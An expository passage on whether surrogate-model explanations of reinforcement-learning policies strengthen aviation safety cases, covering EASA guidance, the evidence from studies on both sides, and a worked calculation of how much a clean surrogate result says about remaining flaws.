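The most detailed official text is the March 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results. The paper distinguishes explainability from learning assurance, the planned work that shows that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite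 and considers explainability impractical without it, so an explanation cannot make up for missing evidence that the system works.

The concept paper lists local approximation, which includes local surrogates, among the methods for explaining single outputs. EASA describes the list as illustrative and mainly applicable to image recognition. It also asks developers to build systems that monitor whether their inputs stay within the specified operating conditions, and to record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

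EASA's section headed "Surrogate modelling" covers fast models that stand in for slow physics simulations of aircraft. It describes such a surrogate as "another step away from reality". But the section's two additional objectives would also suit an audit of a policy. The applicant should establish how accurate the reference model is, and should document and reduce the uncertainty that the surrogate adds.

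*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, discusses AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on them in safety-related work without such verification. The same distinction works well for tools that extract surrogates. An auditor who checks every finding on the policy itself can use almost any surrogate, but one who relies on the surrogate directly must first show that the extraction tool can be trusted.

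None of EASA's material on AI is binding yet. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 13. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would incorporate these specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA later added policies trained by reinforcement learning in a draft of its next concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

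None of these texts accepts a surrogate explanation as sufficient evidence of safety. A developer can include one in the documentation but has to show by other means that the system is safe.

### Do explanations strengthen a safety case?

Supporters value explanations because they give reviewers something specific to challenge. The Federal Reserve asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with the independence and standing to get a model changed. Such experts can do little with a network and a single accuracy figure, but with a decision tree they can ask why speed stops mattering at 60 metres. EASA lists similar benefits, including finding where a model performs poorly, revealing bias and helping to investigate accidents.

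Experiments support this view. Bastani and colleagues found a gap in the policy's experience through the asymmetry in the cart-pole tree. In Liu and Yang's stroke study, GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the planted flaws, though direct queries may have helped.

The opposing view is that explanations make reviewers more confident than the evidence justifies. A short set of sensible rules looks like an account of how the policy works, and the reader can't see what it leaves out. Experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a company can exploit this by supplying a flattering surrogate. Even an honest explanation can mislead. GPT-6 Astra reported problems in the stroke models, and most of those that could be checked failed the check.

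The goal of an assurance argument can also be explainability rather than safety. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, takes this approach for an agent that manages aircraft in a simulation of London's airspace, built with data from over 20 million flights. Controllers need to understand such an agent, but it can give clear reasons for an instruction that brings two aircraft too close together, so a separate argument has to cover that risk.

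Claims in this dispute about how people respond to surrogates rest largely on opinion. The readability tests by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues and by Kohler and colleagues involved no human readers, so they don't show whether a surrogate helps reviewers catch more faults or leads them to approve more unsafe systems. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same safety case for a flawed policy, adding a surrogate for one group, and comparing how many faults each group finds and how often its members approve the policy.

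Much of the disagreement concerns what to conclude when a surrogate reveals nothing wrong. The value of such a result depends on how often the method detects faults. Suppose that 20 percent of policies have a certain type of flaw, that the method detects this flaw with probability q, and that sound policies always pass. The chance that a policy which passes still has the flaw is

0.2(1 − q) / (0.2(1 − q) + 0.8).

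| Detection rate q | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 96% | 1% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 0% | 20% |

A clean result can be strong evidence against one type of flaw and no evidence against another. The 96 percent in the top row is roughly the detection rate in the stroke study, which used large flaws of announced types. The bottom row describes the four-leaf tree and the pocket.

Auditors can measure q for the types of flaw that worry them and report it in the safety case. Even with only query access, they can plant a flaw by altering some of the policy's answers. A colleague who doesn't know about the change then fits and reads the surrogate. If the colleague finds 18 of 20 planted jumps in the output but none of 20 small pockets, the safety case can cite a clean surrogate as evidence against jumps, but it needs the random trials and the runtime check for pockets.
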